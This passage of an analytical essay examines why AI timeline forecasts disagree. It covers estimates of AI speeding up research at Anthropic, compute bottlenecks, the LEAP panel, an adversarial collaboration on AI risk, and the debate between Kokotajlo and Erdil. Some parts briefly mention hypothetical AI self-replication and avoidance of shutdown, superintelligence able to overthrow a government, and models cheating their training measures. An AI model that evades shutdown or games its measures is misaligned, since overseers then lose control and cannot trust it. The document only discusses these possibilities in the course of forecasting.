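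| Self-reported speed-up of research staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The model gives a later date when its runs must also match an estimate of 1.2x for May. Keeping only the runs that fit is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model's structure is right and its inputs were wrong. If the structure is wrong, the few per cent that remain are just the runs with the most extreme inputs. The dates in the table rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent results would be.

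#### Bottlenecks

Faster programmers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas and train models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate to see how large the effect on researchers must be.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at the same rate, the pace of progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allowed for algorithms improving 2 to 3 times as fast. She then assumed that their rate of improvement depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, growing with the square root of each. If experiment compute doesn't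 change, AI therefore has to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that AI would have to multiply labour by about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x. The two figures support each other a little, though the staff figure is a self-report and the other depends on assumptions that could easily be off by a factor of two.

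Putting 10x into the August formula, with the same five-month doubling time and 20x target, leaves just over one doubling. The Automated Coder would then arrive in about April 2027, a year earlier than in the original calculation. This assumes that the 10x figure is accurate and that a speed-up of all research labour can be treated as a coding speed-up.

In the same calculation, the bottleneck is strong enough that a tenfold gain in labour makes algorithms improve only about three times as fast. If experiments depend more on computing power than Cotra assumed, each further gain in labour will help even less. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck could still appear later, and extrapolation cannot account for one that has not yet affected the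 data.

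## Why forecasters disagree about when general AI will arrive

Most of the AI Futures Project's calculations in November 2026 put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Other informed forecasters still expect general AI around the middle of the century. Some of that gap exists because forecasters are answering different questions, but most of it remains when the questions are matched.

### Current positions

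Company leaders' views are the hardest to determine. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted by April 2025 that AGI would arrive within five years. Cotra quotes a more recent statement from Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, which says that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But the threshold concerns the pace of research, so someone could accept that it has been met without expecting AGI soon.

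Two interviews from November 2026 contain more specific forecasts. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier helped repair Laplace's rule.

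Sceptics of current methods often name no year. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
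| Anthropic | November 2026 | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | "May imminently" happen | Cotra |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition | Lifland and colleagues |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, on the same condition | Patel |
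| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | 10–20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
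| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers surveyed by AAAI | March 2025 | AGI from scaling current approaches | 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely | Voss |

### What is left after matching the questions

People who talk about AI timelines may be predicting different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the arrival of an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

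The table contains two forecasts of nearly the same event. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that can automate all white-collar work, which would come close to meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, although LEAP also requires the system to be on sale at a limited price and the panel to agree that it qualifies. The AI Futures Project gives a probability of 35–65% before 2028. Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, the LEAP experts' answers imply a probability of about 20% by 2039. Even the low end of the project's range is well above the panel's figure for a date twelve years later.

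The project's condition doesn't explain the difference either. Spreading the panel's 20% evenly over the years to 2039 gives about 2% before 2028. For the project's 35% to fall that low, a slowdown that prevented the milestone would have to be more than 90% likely. The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, and some of its members have probably changed their forecasts since. But in April, when the panel was answering, Kokotajlo already expected the Automated Coder in mid-2028.

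The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, but its experts seem to expect AI to have large effects before then. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, and another 35% that it would rank with agriculture or higher. The second figure is larger than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but some panellists seem to expect enormous effects from systems that still fall short of LEAP's definition of AGI in some occupation.

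Matching also changes who counts as a sceptic. Erdil is the cautious one in conversation with Kokotajlo, but his median for full automation is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' unconditional median of about 2057 for AGI.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The most thorough study of why forecasters disagree about AI was about its dangers rather than its arrival date. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists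 who knew the subject. The institute started its search for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The median sceptic put in 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Every two weeks, people from opposite sides met in pairs by video, summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which were questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Staff turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

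#### Scoring a crux

Participants estimated how likely each crux was to happen, and what they would then think of the risk. The institute scored a crux by how much uncertainty its answer should remove. The figures in the report match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If a crux has probability *c*, and the estimate would move to *p₁* if it happens and *p₀* if it doesn't, the share of uncertainty that the answer removes on average is

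1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

A forecaster might put the risk of a catastrophe at 25% and give a crux a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate drops to about 6% if the crux happens and rises to about 30% if it doesn't. Those are large movements, but learning how the crux turns out removes only about 5% of the uncertainty that would be removed by learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

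Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this meant superforecasters, and the question removed about 1% of the median sceptic's uncertainty. For the concerned group, it meant well-known alignment researchers, and the question removed about 2% of the median member's uncertainty. News that the alignment researchers had become less worried would not have changed the median sceptic's view at all. Whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group.

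The best question for bringing the groups closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The expected effect is small because the median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and would have raised their risk estimate only from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

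#### Agreement about AI, disagreement about what follows

The two sides hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%, partly because governments had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the continued disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such small changes in view are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

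The sceptics and the concerned participants both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

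The study shows that people can disagree two-hundredfold about AI risk while agreeing that very capable AI will probably arrive this century. It provides much less information about when in the century they expect it, since a 90% chance by 2100 is compatible with a median of 2035 or 2070. The sceptics' date of 2450 does not mean they thought AGI was four centuries away, because an AI could be better than people at nearly all cognitive work without taking control of events. A commenter on the summary also pointed out that the question does not specify whether AI has displaced humans if people willingly follow AI advisers who represent their interests.

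Near-term evidence should also help more to settle a dispute about dates than one about risk. In LEAP's eighth wave, experts forecast that an AI would probably complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters forecast 2028. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours from there takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies a doubling about every 20 months and the superforecasters' date implies one about every 11 months. Kokotajlo assumed a doubling every four months, which gives early 2027. These forecasts will resolve soon, and whoever is wrong will have some reason to change their date for AGI.

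### Whether benchmark gains carry over to useful work

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. A reader who used AI every day at work replied that he saw no sign of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't do his video editor's job.

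Patel answers that an early date requires only AI that is good at AI research, not AI that is useful everywhere, because the improvements it finds will make later models better at other work too. He expects such AI to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

The same question comes up about AI research as about ordinary jobs. Models learn fastest when a computer can score their work. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody first has to define the score, and that turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

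He also argued that methods developed on narrow tests have often turned out to be general. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

These examples are good evidence that narrow tests can produce broad gains, but not that every missing ability will follow. Text prediction improved enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-6, but AI has not replaced the video editor. The evidence from inside Anthropic is similarly limited. As Lorica notes, much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Someone who thinks choosing a research direction is more like video editing than mathematics can reasonably forecast a later date.

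### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The argument for the earliest dates depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, producing still better AI. In the strongest version, called the software-only singularity, the loop needs no additional computing power or human-made data because each generation of AI finds ways to get more out of the same resources. Erdil describes this version as perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

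The loop speeds up if AI's ability to find new ideas grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Suppose AI needs six months to double the efficiency of its own software. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the number of doublings grows without limit as 30 months approaches. If each takes 20% more time, there are fewer than four doublings in those 30 months, and progress keeps slowing. Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration in the first case, but AI might be vastly more capable by then.

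The fast and slow cases are hard to tell apart from early data. The first two doublings would take 10.8 months in the fast case and 13.2 in the slow one, and that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Anthropic's current speed. Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues get a similar answer from a simple model by Tom Davidson, but that model assumes a software-only singularity, so its date is of little use to someone who doubts that assumption.

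METR's report gives the faster case some support, since the investigators were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But they thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI has been the main cause for only a short period.

Experiments are one possible limit because they require scarce chips. Data could be another. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better architectures did. Patel thinks this helps his case because most of the improvement came from better filtering and artificial data, and AI could take over that work from machine-learning researchers. That seems right for pre-training, but for skills that people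 rarely write down, somebody may still have to collect examples from the people who have them.

George Hotz, whose company comma makes a hardware product about as complex as a phone, thinks physical constraints will determine how fast AI develops. In the singularity is nearer's *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he lists what goes wrong when people build things: suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after twenty minutes, a chip warps in the oven. Making a chip takes three months, and more intelligence won't make the ship from China go faster. These problems are strong objections to a forecast of robot factories in 2028, but weaker ones to the software-only singularity, which needs no new chips. They would still limit what the resulting AI could do in its first months.

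### How slowly technologies spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should think of AI as a normal technology, one whose effects depend on how quickly organisations learn to use it. Historically, organisations have been slow to learn to use new technologies. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't run half of their machinery on electricity until about 1920, partly because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

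In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that this way of thinking is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a long delay between AGI and its economic effects, but the usual milestones for AGI don't require wide adoption. Narayanan can therefore be right that jobs will change slowly even if the AI Futures Project is right that AGI will arrive in 2027. Adoption affects the arrival date only indirectly. Sales pay for the next generation of chips, and some skills may be impossible to learn without years of use in real workplaces, so slow adoption could also slow progress toward AGI.

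### Whether present methods are enough

Three quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. This doesn't show that they expect AGI to arrive late, because the question was about a method, not a date. Someone who thinks that one more big idea is needed can still expect that idea next year. The survey also dates from March 2025, and it isn't clear how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach".

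Kokotajlo agrees that current systems have serious limitations, such as needing far more data than people do to learn something. He expects these to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. Faster research can shorten a forecast considerably. If a missing breakthrough has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 23 years. The wait falls to about eight years if AI triples the pace of the search, and to a little over two if AI makes it ten times faster.

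This assumes that more of the same research will find the missing idea. A sceptic may think that AI trained to improve existing methods will be good at that but poor at noticing that the whole approach is wrong. Recent results in mathematics have weakened this objection, but a proof has a definite goal, while nobody can say in advance what the missing idea would look like.

### How much weight the outside view deserves

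In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both groups took an outside view, but they drew on different sets of past cases.

They also disagreed about how far to trust long chains of reasoning. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The sceptics' caution has some merit, because an argument with five independent steps, each 85% likely to be right, has only a 44% chance of being right as a whole. However, the conclusion may be likelier than that, since there are usually other arguments for it.

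Forecasters who accept the same model can still arrive at very different dates if they give it different weights. A model might give AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2029, while Laplace's rule gives about 3% for the same two years. A forecaster who puts 70% of the weight on the model and the rest on the rule gets 50%, and one who puts 18% on the model gets 15%. They could agree about every benchmark and doubling time and still disagree about how often detailed models of new things turn out to be right.

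Recent experience favours giving the model more weight than most superforecasters did, because they underestimated AI by more than the experts did. But it doesn't favour relying on the model alone. The AI Futures Project's August model underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, and a model that can be so wrong after three months can also be wrong in the other direction.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

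Kokotajlo and Erdil have argued about timelines for years, and their dispute shows how these sources of disagreement combine. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Cotra, they estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was four years away (2027), Cotra's 13 (2036) and Erdil's 40 (2063). They also looked for an event that would show who was right. One candidate was Kokotajlo, who doesn't write code, being able to get his ideas for machine-learning experiments built without hiring engineers. He thought this would probably be possible within four years, while Erdil thought it would probably take more than 15.

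According to a review comment posted later with *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, but progress was substantially faster than in the world Erdil had described as his median. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, 23 years earlier than the date he gave in 2023 for remote jobs alone. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, with a median of 2029 in the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, and has since moved it back close to where he started.

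Patel expected Kokotajlo and Erdil's November 2026 conversation to be a debate, but they agreed on more than he had thought. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, while Erdil says 10–20% over the next three years.

#### Where the gap comes from

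Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the next possibilities. He thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot after that. Erdil says he disagrees mainly about this acceleration, the software-only singularity, because he doesn't think the evidence is good enough to give it high credence.

That difference alone is large enough to explain the gap. Suppose both men give a 75% chance that AI research is automated in time. If one gives a 70% chance that the feedback loop then takes off, his probability of superintelligence is 53%. If the other gives 20%, his is 15%. They would agree about what AI will be able to do in 2027 and still disagree by a factor of more than three about superintelligence.

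Erdil's forecasts for 2027 fit this reading, since he expects AI to keep improving. He predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam, and robots that can do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Seeing those things happen would therefore do little to show which of the two is right. A better test is whether AI progress speeds up much further while computing power grows at its usual rate.

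#### Longer horizons

Erdil's numbers fit a constant chance of about 5% each year that general AI arrives, if it hasn't already. This treats AI that surpasses any expert and full automation as one event, though they are not quite the same. It gives a 14% chance of arrival within three years and a median arrival date of 2040, 14 years away. Kokotajlo's figure requires a chance of at least 23% a year over the same three years.

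His hazard rate can't stay that high, because he also thinks progress might stall. In the earlier interview, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI progress would hit a long plateau. If he still believes that, his chance of general AI arriving by 2040 is around 80–90%, compared with Erdil's 50%. Erdil's constant hazard rate gives a chance of about 80% by 2060, so the two forecasts nearly converge by then. They disagree mostly about whether general AI is unusually likely to arrive in the next few years.

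Three years from now, the outcome will be some evidence of who was right, but less than many people will assume. If the explosion happens, it will favour Kokotajlo by a little over three to one, because he gave it a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 15%. If it doesn't, that will favour Erdil by only 1.7 to one, because he gave that outcome an 85% chance and Kokotajlo gave it 50%.

Both men told Patel that their probabilities don't differ hugely, and that either one is high enough to require a serious plan. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, similarly argues that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

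### Selection and incentives

AGI researchers may give early dates partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field. The adversarial collaboration recruited its concerned group partly through a funder that took AI risk seriously and the effective altruism community around it. Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for doing well on questions about the next year or so, where forecasts of little change are usually right.

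The best cruxes also showed that each side listens mostly to its own members. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is a more likely reason than social pressure, since people whose reasoning you respect have probably learned something if they change their minds. Even so, twenty forecasters who trust one another and agree on a date provide much less evidence than twenty who reached that date independently.

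Critics often say that AI companies profit from predicting early dates because such predictions attract investors and staff. Anthropic's statement about imminent acceleration appeared in a document meant for investors. But US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, and warning about dangerous acceleration is an unlikely way to attract investors. Outsiders can't settle the matter because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. The company told METR that it made them to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

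Critics of the companies have incentives too. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier AI development, and an early date makes the case for a pause more urgent. Narayanan's reputation is tied to the idea that AI is a normal technology, and a sudden explosion in AI capabilities would damage it. Podcasters and newspapers get a larger audience for a dramatic date. Academics whose methods have lost out to large language models may find it easier to believe that these models have reached a dead end.

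A forecaster's motives are a poor predictor of what they will say. Erdil works for a leading AI company and gives a later date for general AI than Kokotajlo, who left one. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress.

The best available check is to compare forecasts with results. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype, but even his forecasts proved too slow. Anyone who ignored the company leaders because of their incentives, and trusted superforecasters because they had no obvious stake in AI, would have made worse forecasts over the next 18 months. This was only one period, though, and a group that always predicts fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast.
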